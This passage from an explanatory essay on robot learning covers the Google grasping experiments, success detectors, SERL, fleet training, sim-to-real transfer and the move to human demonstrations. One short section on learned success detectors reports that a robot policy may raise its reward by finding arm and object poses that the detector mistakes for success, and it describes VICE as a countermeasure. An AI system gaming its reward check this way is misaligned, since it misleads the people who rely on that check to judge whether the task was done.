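The organisers designed the 2026 contest around these weaknesses. CASP (2026) lists antibodies, drug-like molecules, RNA and very large proteins among its main subjects. It also advises laboratories that a structure is probably too easy for the contest if DeepMind's 2024 program, AlphaFold 3, can already predict it well. Average scores may therefore be lower than in earlier years even if the programs have improved.

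The conference to discuss the results began in Rome on 30 November. On the same day, the news agency Xinhua reported that a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin had won several first places, including for single proteins and antibody complexes. The team's system runs several prediction programs and selects the best of their results. The information came from the supercomputer centre and included the team's rankings but not the accuracy of the winning predictions.

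*Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng et al., 2026) tested how well general-purpose AI agents that write and run code can predict protein structures. The best agents did reasonably well with access to databases of sequences and structures, but much worse without it. They were also barely better than chance at choosing the best of their own predictions, whereas AlphaFold 2's confidence estimates are fairly reliable for this.

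### Designing new proteins

The archive is less useful for protein design, where the aim is to invent a sequence that does a particular job, such as attaching to a virus. A chain of 100 amino acids has 20¹⁰⁰ possible sequences. A new design has no laboratory result to look up, so someone has to make the protein and test it.

Testing designed proteins takes a lot of laboratory work. The organisers of an international design contest that opened in September 2026 will test at least 5,000 candidates, according to *“长江杯”全球AI蛋白质设计挑战赛启动* (江, 2026). For each candidate, they must get cells to produce the protein, then purify it and measure what it does. They plan to keep the data so that researchers can use it to improve later models. But a test of one design provides only indirect evidence about the next, whereas a laboratory structure can be used to score every later prediction for the same protein.

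## The cost of learning on real robots

A robot that learns by trial and error needs time for every attempt, because its arm moves no faster on the millionth grasp than on the first. By contrast, laboratories need to determine a protein's structure only once.

Learning to grasp objects was slow even though researchers automated almost all of the checking. In *Learning Hand-Eye Coordination for Robotic Grasping with Deep Learning* (2016), Levine, Pastor and colleagues at Google had between 6 and 14 robot arms at a time practise picking household and office objects out of metal bins. The robots judged their own results and made more than 800,000 attempts over two months.

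### One grasp from start to finish

By the end of the experiment, an attempt went like this:

1. A camera above the robot's shoulder photographed the bin.
2. The program sampled 64 possible movements of the gripper, and a neural network estimated each one's chance of leading to a successful grasp. The program then sampled again around the best six. After three rounds it started on the best movement it had found. It went through all this two to five times a second, so it could react if an object rolled away.
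3. The gripper closed as soon as closing on the spot looked at least 90% as promising as moving further.
4. The robot read the position of its fingers. If they had stopped more than a centimetre apart, there was something between them.
5. Thin objects escaped that test, so the arm also moved out of the camera's view for a photograph, dropped whatever it was holding into the bin, and let the camera take a second photograph. A difference between the two pictures meant that the grasp had succeeded.

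Dropping the object also reset the task, since the object landed in a new position for the next attempt. The bins had sloping sides to stop objects from getting wedged in the corners. People only had to switch the robots on and change the objects from time to time. The gripper fingers wore down unevenly over the months, and by the end no two looked quite alike. This variation helped the network learn to work with grippers of slightly different shapes.

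Few tasks are this convenient. Random movements picked something up in 10–30% of attempts, so an untrained robot could expect its first success within about ten tries, whereas the toy arm with the cup needed a million. A robot can also reset a grasping task by letting go of the object, but it can't reset a folding task that way, because a dropped shirt doesn't unfold itself.

### How a success detector can go wrong

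Two photographs of a bin can look the same if the dropped object is small. Google's next grasping system, QT-Opt, used the same test. Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues (2018) examined 28 apparent failures by its best version and found that three were successes the test had missed.

The camera's viewpoint causes other errors. Telrandhe and Sharma (2026), in *Practice Is Not Free*, built a small arm that moves a cube from a table into a tray and back again, while a camera tracks the cube. They had to correct their detector three times:

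- From the camera's angle, the centre of a cube resting in the tray appeared to lie outside the tray. The detector now uses the point where the cube touches the surface.
- A cube in mid-air could appear to be in the tray. The detector now waits until the cube has stayed almost still for 15 frames.
- The arm hid the tray just as it let go. A placement now also counts if the gripper opens in the right area and the cube has left the table.

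Learning can survive occasional mistakes of this kind, as QT-Opt did. Mistakes that a policy can learn to cause are more harmful. Many newer systems use a neural network trained on example images as the detector. The reward is then log p, where p is the network's estimate of the probability that the task is complete. Luo, Hu and colleagues (2024) warn in *SERL* that a policy may raise p by finding an odd arrangement of arm and object that the network mistakes for success.

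A method called VICE counters this by adding every situation the policy reaches to the detector's examples of failure and retraining the detector, so any trick the policy finds should soon stop working. The policy's real successes are also labelled as failures, so the detector has to rely on the original examples of success to recognise them.

These errors are consistent with the full reading of verifier's law. But for a fixed task such as moving one cube, an ordinary webcam and a few rules were enough to check whether the robot had succeeded.

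### Where a robot's time goes

Telrandhe and Sharma also recorded what each attempt used up. With their simpler rule for choosing the next attempt, every success took about 50 seconds of robot time:

| Activity | Share of robot time | Seconds per success |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 54% | 27 |
| Failed attempts | 20% | 10 |
| Returning to the starting pose and waiting for the detector | 26% | 13 |

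The arm takes about five seconds to return after each attempt, which accounts for roughly half of the time in the last row. An instant check would therefore have saved only about an eighth of the robot's time. The measurement covers just 31 minutes with one cube, and the robot was running fixed policies, not learning. Still, it gives a rough idea of how v compares with t in the earlier formula, N × (t + v).

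The original design did not include the return to the starting pose. The policy that puts the cube in the tray worked the first time when run on its own, but failed five times out of five in the continuous loop. It failed because each attempt began wherever the previous one had ended, while all its training examples began from the same pose. A reset therefore has to reposition the robot as well as the object.

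Each success also used about 7,700 degrees of joint movement, or 21 full turns across the arm's motors, and 2.3 seconds of a person's time. Under a second rule, the robot called for help after two failures in a row, and the human time per success rose to 10.4 seconds. Most of the increase came from cubes the arm had knocked out of reach, including one that took 130 seconds to put back. Human help is hard to plan for because a few accidents can account for most of it.

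### The Google grasping experiments

| | Levine and colleagues, 2016 | QT-Opt, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Robots | 6 to 14 | 7 |
| Grasp attempts | More than 800,000 | 580,000, then 28,000 more |
| Duration | Two months | Four months, with about 800 hours of robot time |
| Success on new objects | 80% of 100 attempts | 96% of 714 attempts |

The 2016 system also did better than a hand-designed one, which succeeded in 65% of attempts at the same test. More practice reduced failures when the robots had to empty a bin without putting objects back. A network trained on about the first eighth of the data failed in 47.5% of attempts, one trained on the first half failed in 25%, and one trained on all of it failed in 17.5%.

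The 2016 network predicted whether moving the gripper to a certain place and closing it would work. QT-Opt improved on this by estimating the eventual reward for each action, as the Atari program DQN did, so it could learn that an action was useful even if the grasp came later. It learned to separate blocks that were too close together to grasp, and to knock over a ketchup bottle so that the gripper could pick it up.

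Kalashnikov and colleagues tested both methods on new objects. The 2016 method succeeded in 67% of attempts after training on 400,000 grasps from QT-Opt's robots. QT-Opt reached 87% with the full 580,000, which included attempts the older method couldn't use, and still reached 78% with only 320,000. The check was the same, so most of the difference must come from the method. Training on the 28,000 further grasps then raised QT-Opt's success rate from 87% to 96%. The robots made these grasps with the latest policy, so the new data contained the mistakes it was still making.

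QT-Opt's policy made more decisions than the 2016 one, including when to open and close the gripper, and random actions succeeded too rarely to learn from. QT-Opt therefore began with a simple hand-written routine that lowered the gripper at a random spot, closed it and lifted. This worked 15–30% of the time and supplied the early data. The learned policy took over data collection once it succeeded 50% of the time. As with the shaped rewards in Dota 2, a little human knowledge greatly reduced the search.

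The 800 robot-hours of data took four months to collect, although seven robots working without a break could have finished in less than five days. This was partly because the grasps came from several separate experiments. The robots also needed people nearby. Someone changed the objects every four hours during working hours, and at night and at weekends a hardware fault could stop a robot for hours before anyone noticed.

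### Converting games into robot time

Game programs usually practised far more than these robots, but how much more depends on the unit used to measure practice. Atari researchers count frames rather than games. Agent57 needed slightly fewer than 80 billion frames for Skiing. At 60 frames a second, 80 billion frames last about 42 years.

| Learner | Attempts | Decisions | Time at normal speed |
|---|---|---|---|
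| DQN, one Atari game | – | 50 million | 39 days |
| Agent57, Skiing | – | About 20 billion | 41 years |
| TD-Gammon | 1.5 million games | – | 28 years, at ten minutes a game |
| AlphaGo Zero, three-day run | 4.9 million games | About 1 billion | See the next table |
| Levine and colleagues | More than 800,000 grasps | 2.9 million | Two months for 6 to 14 robots |
| QT-Opt | 580,000 grasps | Up to 12 million | 33 days for one robot |

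Go has no natural speed, so the conversion needs an assumption about what a game or a move corresponds to. Suppose a grasp takes ten seconds. QT-Opt's grasps averaged about five seconds and contained at most 20 decisions, or at least a quarter of a second for each decision. AlphaGo Zero's 4.9 million games, at 200 moves a game, then convert as follows:

| Assumption | Equivalent robot time |
|---|---|
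| Each game takes as long as a ten-second grasp | 1.6 years |
| Each move takes a quarter of a second, like one decision within a grasp | 8 years |
| Each move takes as long as a ten-second grasp | 310 years |
| Each position in the program's search takes a quarter of a second | 12,000 years |

Counting a game as one grasp makes sense for comparing the number of verdicts, since each produces a single result. But it understates the amount of practice, because a game contains at least ten times as many decisions as a grasp. Counting every move as a whole grasp overstates it. Comparing decisions with decisions seems fairest, and it puts AlphaGo Zero's practice at roughly eight robot-years or somewhat more.

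Even that leaves out the search of 1,600 positions before each move. A robot without a simulator would have to try each of those possibilities physically.

QT-Opt's 33 days are slightly less than the 39 days of play that DQN used for a single Atari game. The tasks are too different to show which program learned more efficiently, and the scripted routine helped QT-Opt. But robots don't always need more experience than game programs. An emulator can run 39 days of play at high speed, whereas collecting 33 days of robot experience in less time requires buying more robots.

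### Learning one task in an hour

Later systems needed far less practice because each concentrated on one narrow task. SERL, a free software package from Luo, Hu and colleagues, trained a robot arm to insert a circuit board, route a cable or move an object between bins. Each task's policy took 25 to 50 minutes to train on average and succeeded in all or nearly all of its tests.

SERL's learning algorithm learns more from each attempt. It stores everything the robot does and updates the network several times for every action. Half the data in each update comes from the robot's own practice and half from earlier sources such as human demonstrations, so the robot doesn't have to find its first success by chance. When the task is to move an object, SERL also trains a second policy to put it back, so the reset is automatic.

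Its successor, HIL-SERL, also learns from a person's corrections during practice. In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) began each task with 20 to 30 demonstrations. While the robot practised, a person could take over with a hand-held controller whenever it went wrong. After one to two and a half hours, the robots could fit a timing belt, assemble parts of a computer and flick a block out of a Jenga tower with a whip, with near-perfect success on almost every task.

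The only reward in HIL-SERL came from a detector of task completion. Policies trained with it succeeded about twice as often, on average, as policies that only imitated the same amount of human data, and they completed tasks 1.8 times as fast. This is good evidence for the modest form of verifier's law. A robot that practices with a check on the result can perform much better than its human examples, provided people first make success common enough to learn from.

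These fast results depend heavily on how much the objects' starting positions vary. *Mulligan* (Ankile, Dong and colleagues, 2026) notes that such systems have done best when those positions vary by only centimetres. In one simulated task, with the same check for success in both cases, HIL-SERL reached a 94% success rate from a narrow range of starting positions and 2% from a wide one. Without human corrections, its underlying algorithm fell from 84% to 0%.

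Other teams have also had less success with HIL-SERL on their own tasks. In *WorldSample* (Xue, Xu and colleagues, 2026), it averaged 56% success on five tasks after 83 minutes of training, and only 10% on the assembly task. An hour of practice is therefore not always enough, though different robots, objects or settings may explain part of the gap.

Ankile and colleagues try to make better use of the operator's time. They found that one policy succeeded in 86% of attempts overall, and 95% of its failures came from a quarter of the starting positions. An operator who places objects at random therefore spends most of their time on positions the robot can already handle. Their method starts each new round from positions where the policy has just failed and from the parts of the table it has explored least. Combined with a network that learns from failures as well as successes, this raised success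 rates on three real tasks to 10 to 34 percentage points above those of a standard method of learning from corrections. But a person still had to place the objects for every attempt. Each task began with 100 demonstrations, and each later round took 50 or 100 supervised attempts, plus 50 more to measure progress.

Human help remains standard in this line of work. *ReF-HIL* (September 2026) also starts from 20 demonstrations per task and relies on corrections during practice. Practising in a simulator first can replace some of this help. *SimLauncher* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) needed only 20 to 42 minutes of practice on the real robot to reach 100% success in tests of 20 attempts, but the researchers reset the objects and assigned the rewards by hand.

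### Getting more out of each attempt

A physical attempt reveals the result of one sequence of actions. WorldSample tries to estimate what would have happened if the robot had moved slightly differently. It uses a world model, a neural network that predicts what the cameras would see after a given series of actions:

1. The robot makes a real attempt.
2. The program takes a stretch of that attempt and changes the actions a little.
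3. The world model generates a video of the likely result.
4. A second network judges whether the video shows success.
5. The policy learns from a mixture of real and generated attempts, and the new real footage also improves the world model.

Xue and colleagues compared this with HIL-SERL, giving both methods 20 demonstrations per task:

| Task | HIL-SERL | WorldSample |
|---|---|---|
| Pushing | 84% in 30 minutes | 95% in 24 minutes |
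| Insertion | 63% in 60 minutes | 95% in 30 minutes |
| Sorting | 66% in 75 minutes | 95% in 50 minutes |
| Picking and placing | 55% in 110 minutes | 84% in 100 minutes |
| Assembly | 10% in 140 minutes | 42% in 120 minutes |

The generated attempts improved the final policy more than they shortened training. Average success rose from 56% to 82%, while average training time fell from 83 to 64 minutes. They shortened training least on the two tasks that took longest.

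The world model can be wrong about what happens when objects touch, and a policy trained too heavily on its videos may learn to value actions that don't work. WorldSample gives generated attempts less weight while the policy is still uncertain, and it balances generated successes against generated failures. This makes trials easier to run but the check on them less reliable, because one network is now evaluating events that another network generated.

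### Ninety-six robots

Fleets offer a more direct way to collect experience. In *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), 96 identical two-armed robots practised packing a phone, its charger, cable, case and manual into a box. They began with a policy trained on human demonstrations and corrections, which succeeded in 79.2% of tests. After that, operators only marked each attempt as a success or a failure, watched for danger and reset the scene.

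When a robot failed, the program took up to three seconds of video and joint positions from just before the end of the attempt. It searched the whole fleet's successful attempts for the ten most similar stretches, then trained the network on those more often. It used the failures only to choose these stretches, so the network learned to copy only successful actions.

The fleet made 9,834 attempts in one working day, which added up to 660 hours of robot time. The resulting policy succeeded in 98.3% of 120 tests on two robots not used in training. People steering the same type of robot by remote control succeeded 75% of the time.

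QT-Opt's robots had needed four months to collect a similar number of hours. A larger fleet reduces the calendar time, but the total robot time stays the same or grows. Each robot in the experiment practised for the same length of time whatever the fleet's size, so a larger fleet also collected more data. The policy reached 86.7% with 16 robots, but with eight it ended up worse than when it started.

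The training method mattered as much as the number of attempts. When the researchers trained with 16 robots but had the network practise all successful attempts equally, the success rate was only 64.2%. The operators' verdicts were just as accurate in that run, but the network learned less from them.

With this many robots, something is nearly always broken. During the day, 30 faults affected 22 of the robots, about one new fault every 22 minutes. The software let the other robots carry on, so faults took up only 1.3% of the robot time. Differences in speed could have wasted more time. The researchers estimate that if every robot had waited for the slowest one before each policy update, the fleet would have completed only a third as many attempts.

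### What is still expensive

The fleet finished 24 attempts a minute, so on average someone had to judge a result and prepare a new scene every two and a half seconds. If each reset took 30 seconds, resets alone would have kept 12 people busy. Judging whether a phone box is properly packed takes a moment, but emptying it and laying out the contents again takes longer. Automating the judgement would help, but people would still have to do the resets. Replacing them would require a reset as convenient as the grasping robots dropping what they had picked up, or a second policy that unpacks the box as reliably as the first one packs it.

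Proving that a robot is reliable also takes many attempts. A success rate of 98.3% means two failures in 120. Showing with 95% confidence that a policy fails less than once in a thousand attempts would require about 3,000 consecutive successes. At four minutes each, including the reset, that is 200 hours of robot time, almost a third of what the fleet used for training. The argument that the whole policy needs verifying is strong here, because checking one box is much easier than checking that the packer is reliable. Most of the time is still spent running the robot, though, and a better detector would hardly reduce it.

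Each of these policies also performs only the task it trained on. If a household robot had to learn a hundred chores and each took as much practice as packing a phone, it would need 66,000 hours, or seven and a half years of nonstop practice, assuming that nothing it learned from one chore helped with the next. The policies might still fail in an unfamiliar kitchen.

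## Robots trained in simulators, 2017–2026

A simulator gives a robot the advantages that game programs had. Attempts take little time and damage nothing, and the computer has the exact position of every object and can reset the scene instantly. If the difficulty of running physical trials held robots back, simulated practice should help a great deal, provided the skills also work on real machines.

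Skills learned in a simulator often work less well on a physical robot, because the simulator only approximates friction, weight, motor delays and sensor errors. Researchers call this loss of performance the sim-to-real gap. Chess programs don't face it, because they practise and compete under identical rules.

### Randomising friction

Suppose a robot arm has to slide a puck to a target on a table. If the arm lets go of the puck at speed v, friction stops it after a distance

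d = v² / (2μg),

where g is the acceleration due to gravity (9.8 m/s²) and μ is the coefficient of friction, which is lower for slippery surfaces. If the simulator sets μ to 0.5 and the arm releases the puck at one metre per second, the puck slides 10 cm. A policy trained in this simulator learns to let go 10 cm before the target. If μ is really 0.2, the puck slides 26 cm and overshoots by about 15 cm.

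Measuring friction more carefully helps only so much, because it can vary even across the surface of one object. A technique called domain randomisation trains the policy on many versions of the simulator instead:

1. At the start of each episode, the program draws a value of μ from a wide range and keeps it until the episode ends.
2. The policy has to push the puck to the target without access to that value.
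3. The learning algorithm rewards success at every value, so a policy that works only when μ is 0.5 does badly.
4. If the policy has a memory, it can adapt. When its first push sends the puck too far, it can push more gently the next time.
5. The finished policy runs on the real arm without further training. It should cope if the real table behaves like one of the simulated ones.

Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017) tried this with a real arm and puck in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*. They drew the friction value from between 0.1 and 5 and also randomised 94 other properties, including masses and delays. The reward depended only on whether the puck was within 7 cm of the target. Training took about 100 million steps, which a cluster of 100 processor cores simulated in eight hours. A real arm would have needed more than six weeks.

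The policy succeeded in 89% of attempts on the real arm. When the researchers kept friction fixed during training and randomised everything else, success fell to 48%. The fully randomised policy still succeeded in 91% of attempts with a packet of chips attached to the bottom of the puck, which changed how it slid. Each figure comes from at most a few dozen attempts, but randomising friction made a large difference, and success was checked the same way throughout.

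The same idea works for images. In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) trained a network on simulated pictures with random, unrealistic textures, so that the real world might look like "just another variation". The network could then locate real objects to within 1.5 cm.

### OpenAI's robot hand

OpenAI applied domain randomisation to a much harder machine, a five-fingered hand with 24 joints. The hand had been on sale since 2005, but few people used it because it was difficult to control. In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*, Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues (2018) trained it to turn a block in its palm to a series of requested orientations. Each attempt ended when the hand dropped the block, took too long or completed 50 turns.

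They trained separate policies with different parts of the randomisation switched off and ran each one ten times on the real hand:

| Simulator used for training | Median number of turns in a row on the real hand |
|---|---|
| All randomisation | 13 |
| No sensor noise | 8.5 |
| Fixed physical properties, such as friction and mass | 2 |
| No extra effects, such as motor delays | 2 |
| No randomisation | 0 |

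In simulation, the fully randomised policy had a median of 50 turns, the maximum. Randomisation therefore narrowed the sim-to-real gap without closing it.

Randomisation also made learning much slower. The hand needed about 3 years of simulated practice without it and 100 years with it, so the number of attempts, N in the earlier training formula N × (t + v), rose about thirtyfold. This was practical because OpenAI's computers simulated 100 years in 50 hours. A physical hand would have worn out long before completing that much practice, and breakages were a serious problem even during the short tests.

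Andrychowicz and colleagues didn't use the hand's touch sensors, because the sensors' readings depend on things that are hard to simulate, including air pressure and temperature. The method worked less well with other objects. The median was 5 turns for an eight-sided prism, and the hand never completed more than a few turns with a ball, perhaps because the simulator didn't randomise how objects roll.

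### The Rubik's cube

In 2019 the same hand manipulated a Rubik's cube. A neural network controlled the fingers, while a conventional program called the Kociemba solver computed the sequence of moves (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, 2019). People often mistakenly describe the network as solving the puzzle.

OpenAI automated the choice of what to randomise. Training started with a single value for each property, such as friction. A program widened the range of values whenever the policy did well at the edge of the current range, and narrowed it when the policy did badly. Over several months the policy accumulated about 13,000 years of simulated practice, compared with 40,000 years for OpenAI Five, the company's Dota 2 program.

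The best policy then had ten attempts on the real hand, all with the same sequence of moves:

| How the system tracked the cube's faces | Success when the cube needs 15 face turns | Success when it needs 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors inside the cube | 60% | 20% |
| Cameras only | 20% | 0% |

No scrambled cube needs more than 26 quarter turns to solve, and almost all need fewer. The hand also has to flip the whole cube between turns, so the full sequence takes 43 steps and the easier one 22. Small failure rates add up over so many steps. A hand that completed each step 97% of the time would get through 22 steps in about half of its attempts and all 43 in about a quarter.

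Anyone can see whether a Rubik's cube is solved, and the simulator could check each step perfectly. On the real robot hand, the fingers hid much of the cube from the cameras, so the system had trouble tracking the cube's faces. The policy needed to know their positions to choose its movements, whether or not anyone was grading the result.

Akkaya and colleagues also reran a block-turning policy from 2018 after modifying the robot hand, and the policy's average fell from 18.8 turns to 4.0.

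### Walking on rough ground

Simulated training worked much better for walking. *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain* (2020) describes a controller trained in simulation for ANYmal, a four-legged robot. The robot walked through mud, snow, rubble and thick vegetation, none of which were included in its training.

That robot had to feel its way with its feet. *Learning robust perceptive locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild* (Miki, Lee and colleagues, 2022) added a map of the ground from cameras or laser sensors. Such maps are often wrong, because snow can leave gaps in them, a shiny floor can look like a trench, and tall grass can look solid. Training therefore had two stages. A "teacher" policy first learned by reinforcement learning in a simulator that gave it the exact shape of the ground. A "student" policy, the only one later run on the real robot, then learned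 to choose the same actions from noisy, incomplete maps and what it could sense from its own joints.

With the map, the robot reliably climbed steps of up to 30.5 cm, while the version without it began to struggle at 20 cm. It also completed a 2.2 km mountain hike in Switzerland in 78 minutes without falling, and a hiking planner gives 76 minutes for a person. (It stopped for new batteries and to have a detached "shoe" put back on.)

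Training also became much faster. *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that simulating thousands of robots at once on a graphics processor produced a usable walking policy within minutes. By July 2026 a single policy could guide a four-legged robot over stairs, gaps and fallen branches, according to *Agile perceptive multi-skill locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild* (2026). The robot briefly reached 6 metres per second while jumping down from obstacles.

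However, a robot can learn basic walking without a simulator. Haarnoja, Ha and colleagues (2018) taught Minitaur, a small four-legged robot, to walk in a modest number of real trials (*Learning to Walk via Deep Reinforcement Learning*). Walking may therefore have come early partly because it is easier to learn than handling objects.

### Drone racing and robot soccer

In 2023 a drone called Swift raced three human champions around a track with seven gates. Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023) report the results in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*:

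| Opponent | Races | Won by Swift |
|---|---|---|
| Alex Vanover, 2019 Drone Racing League champion | 9 | 5 |
| Thomas Bitmatta, two-time MultiGP world champion | 7 | 4 |
| Marvin Schaepper, three-time Swiss champion | 9 | 6 |

Swift won 15 of 25 races. A drone evenly matched with its opponents would have about a one in five chance of winning at least 15, so the match record alone is weak evidence that Swift was better. Swift also flew the fastest race, half a second ahead of the best human time. Eight of its ten losses came from hitting a gate or the other drone.

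Swift's policy trained for 50 minutes on one workstation. The simulator rewarded it at every step for getting closer to the next gate, keeping that gate in view and flying smoothly. Each simulated drone began at a random gate, so the policy could practise the end of the track before it had mastered the beginning.

Kaufmann and colleagues flew an early policy around the real track for about 50 seconds, measured how the drone's movements and position estimates differed from the simulator's, and added those differences to the simulator instead of randomising its physics. They then trained the policy a little longer. In simulated tests with realistic errors, a policy trained with ordinary domain randomisation couldn't complete a lap, but one trained with Swift's method could.

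Swift had some advantages over the pilots, including a reaction time of 40 milliseconds, compared with 220 milliseconds for the pilots. But it depended on the track looking the same as in training and, unlike the pilots, couldn't continue after a crash.

Soccer adds an opponent and a ball. In September 2026 the robotics company Skild AI announced that its model S1 had learned to play through more than 140 years of simulated self-play. According to Humanoids Daily's *Skild AI’s S1 Learns Soccer* (2026), S1 first practised drills such as dribbling and kicking, each with its own reward and a human example to follow. During self-play it was rewarded only for goals, and it learned to shield the ball, tackle and get up after a fall. S1 can control a real humanoid in play against people and other robots. This is a much weaker test than Swift's races against champions, and Skild has not yet published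 how it transferred the policy.

### Why handling objects took longer

A drone in flight touches only air, and a walking robot mostly touches the ground with its feet. If a foot slips, the robot can often correct the mistake with its next step. A robot hand works entirely through contact, and if a finger is slightly out of place, the hand may drop the object and be unable to recover it. *ConCent* (2026) notes that even subtle errors in simulated contact can change the outcome, and that domain randomisation often fails for this kind of task.

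*One Demonstration, Many Objects* (2026) describes a policy, trained with an earlier method, that positioned the robot's fingers well on the lid of a box but didn't press hard enough to open the real one. It also reports that a lot of finger movement could look stable in the simulator but break the hand's contact with a real object. Sensors and motors add further errors. *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026) says simulated training spread slowly from walking to hands because sensors and motors are hard to model.

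Household objects are also soft and vary widely. According to *VIRAL* (2025), modern simulators can in principle model cloth, liquids and food, but adjusting a simulator to match the stiffness of each garment or the friction of each oil stain may take more effort than collecting data from real robots. By contrast, a simulator for walking needs to model only one robot and a variety of ground.

Rewards for handling tasks also take more work to design. *Sim-to-Real Reinforcement Learning for Vision-Based Dexterous Manipulation on Humanoids* (2025) points out that many walking tasks can use variations of one reward, while each handling task usually needs its own. Engineers often write a reward, train a policy, test it on the robot and then revise the reward.

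As recently as January 2025, the survey *Humanoid Locomotion and Manipulation* found only a few studies in which skills that combined walking with handling objects had transferred from a simulator to a real robot.

### Starting from many positions

Results from 2026 suggest that this divide is narrowing. A system called OmniReset makes better use of the simulator's free resets. Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning*, started practice attempts from four kinds of position:

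- the object lies on the table, and the gripper is somewhere else;
- the gripper is at or near the object;
- the gripper already holds the object in the air;
- the object is almost where it should be, such as a peg partly in its hole.

The robot thus succeeds early, as the Atari programs did when they started near the end of a game. But OmniReset needs no recorded demonstration, and nobody specifies the order in which the robot should pass through these positions. The policies first learned to finish from nearby, then from farther away. They also found their own methods, such as flipping a drawer over and pushing it into a cabinet without ever gripping it firmly.

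All six tasks used the same reward, mainly for completing the task, bringing the object closer to its goal and keeping the gripper near the object. The trained policies took the exact position of every object as input, information a real robot doesn't have. Yin and colleagues therefore recorded 80,000 simulated runs and trained a second policy to copy them using camera images.

| Policy | Inserting a peg | Screwing in a table leg | Inserting a drawer |
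|---|---|---|---|
| Exact positions, simulator | 95% | 94% | 90% |
| Cameras, simulator | 55% | 44% | 84% |
| Cameras, real robot | 85% | 56% | 15% |
| Imitation of 100 real demonstrations, real robot | 2% | 2% | 2% |

The comparison with imitation is lopsided, because one policy had 80,000 examples and the other 100, but it illustrates how useful generating examples by computer can be. The robot succeeded partly by retrying, and inserted the peg on its first try only 22% of the time.

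For the drawer, success fell from 84% in the simulator to 15% on the real robot, so the sim-to-real gap remains large for some tasks. For the peg, success was higher on the real robot than in the simulator, perhaps because the simulated tests varied the lighting and camera positions more. OmniReset has so far handled only rigid objects with a simple gripper, and it may be hard to extend to two arms or a hand with fingers.

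Language models can do some of the work of designing rewards. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) describes Eureka, a system whose automatically written rewards beat those of human experts in 83% of 29 simulated environments. A successor, DrEureka, also chooses how much to randomise each physical property.

### Simulators copied from real scenes

Other developers are trying to reduce the work of building the simulator. World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) describes a system that records a real robot, its surroundings and the objects it has to handle, then reconstructs them as a simulation. The company checks each reconstruction by running the same movements on the real robot and in the simulation, then comparing the results. The company can then create thousands of variations of the simulation with different lighting, clutter and physical properties.

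World Labs reports that policies trained entirely in these simulations transferred to several kinds of real robot. In separate hour-long demonstrations, robots plugged in cables, moved test tubes and picked single pencils out of a pile without help. Simulators used to handle flexible objects such as cables badly. However, the company chose the tasks itself, and an hour is too short to reveal much about rare failures. Each new task also still needs its own reconstruction.

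Robots can also practise in invented scenes. *Scaling Sim-to-Real VLA Reinforcement Learning with Generative 3D Worlds* (2026) describes tests in which a policy trained in computer-generated rooms put a real knife on a cutting board, while a policy trained only by imitation dropped it. But when the first policy was used to put an eraser in a mug, the eraser slipped out of the robot's grip.

A good simulator also makes checking easier. World Labs tested different versions of its policies on passing a cube from one arm to the other, running 2,000 simulated and 100 real trials for each version. The versions that did better in simulation also did better on the real robot, so developers could discard weak policies without using a robot. But ranking policies correctly is easier than predicting how often the best one will fail.

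### Simulator quality or ease of checking?

In robotics, progress has followed the usefulness of simulators more closely than the ease of judging results. Checking whether a peg is in its hole is as easy as checking whether a robot has fallen over, yet robots hiked up mountains years before they could reliably assemble furniture. The best evidence comes from experiments that changed the simulator but kept the task and the check the same. Randomising the simulator raised the robot hand's median from 0 turns to 13, and varying the simulated friction nearly doubled the puck-pushing arm's success rate.

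A simulator doesn't have to be very accurate to be useful. Peng and colleagues gave their real and simulated arms the same commands and found that the joints moved quite differently, but the policy trained in simulation still worked on the real arm. ANYmal crossed snow even though its simulator had never included any. A simulator's errors matter only if they are large enough to make the robot fail, and a walking robot can tolerate larger errors than a robot hand inserting a drawer.

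The full reading of verifier's law has some support here, because walking and racing have convenient graded rewards, while folding clothes doesn't. Poor simulation and difficult checking may both delay progress on clothes. But for rigid objects, OmniReset used one simple reward for six tasks, and its drawer policy still failed on most real attempts, a problem that better grading in the simulator wouldn't fix.

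Better simulators do not explain all of the recent progress either. OmniReset's gains in simulation came from more varied starting positions and more attempts run in parallel. With fewer parallel attempts, the robot learned to finish the task when it started near the goal but had trouble completing it from the beginning.

For everyday objects, building a suitable simulator has often taken more work than recording people doing the task. *Sumo* (April 2026) concluded that most success with real-world handling had so far come from human demonstrations.

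## The turn to human demonstrations, 2021–2026

In July 2021 OpenAI confirmed that it had closed its robotics team, less than two years after its robot hand had manipulated a Rubik's cube. Co-founder Wojciech Zaremba said it made sense to move to fields where training data was easier to get, VentureBeat reported. According to *OpenAI disbands its robotics team* (Shao, 2026), the team had wound down in 2020, and Zaremba also thought other methods offered a more efficient path to human-like AI. OpenAI concentrated on language models, which could learn from text that people had already written.

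The games researcher Julian Togelius considered robots a poor fit for any "episode-hungry" kind of learning because they break, drain their batteries and move slowly. He expected simulators to take over. Simulators largely did take over for walking, but many laboratories began recording people instead to teach robots to handle objects.

### Behaviour cloning

Most of these recordings come from teleoperation, in which a person steers a robot through a task. Potter (2026), in *How to Train Your Robot*, describes the usual procedure. While the person folds a shirt or pours water with the robot's arms, a computer stores the camera images, the robot's joint positions and the person's commands. A neural network then learns to predict the command from the rest. This is behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, and in one common version training reduces the loss

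L = average of ‖π(o) − a‖²,

where o is what the cameras and sensors recorded at one moment, a is the person's action, and π(o) is the policy's prediction. If the person moved the gripper 3 cm to the right and the policy predicted 2 cm, the squared error is 1. AlphaStar's first stage of training, on human replays, was also behaviour cloning.

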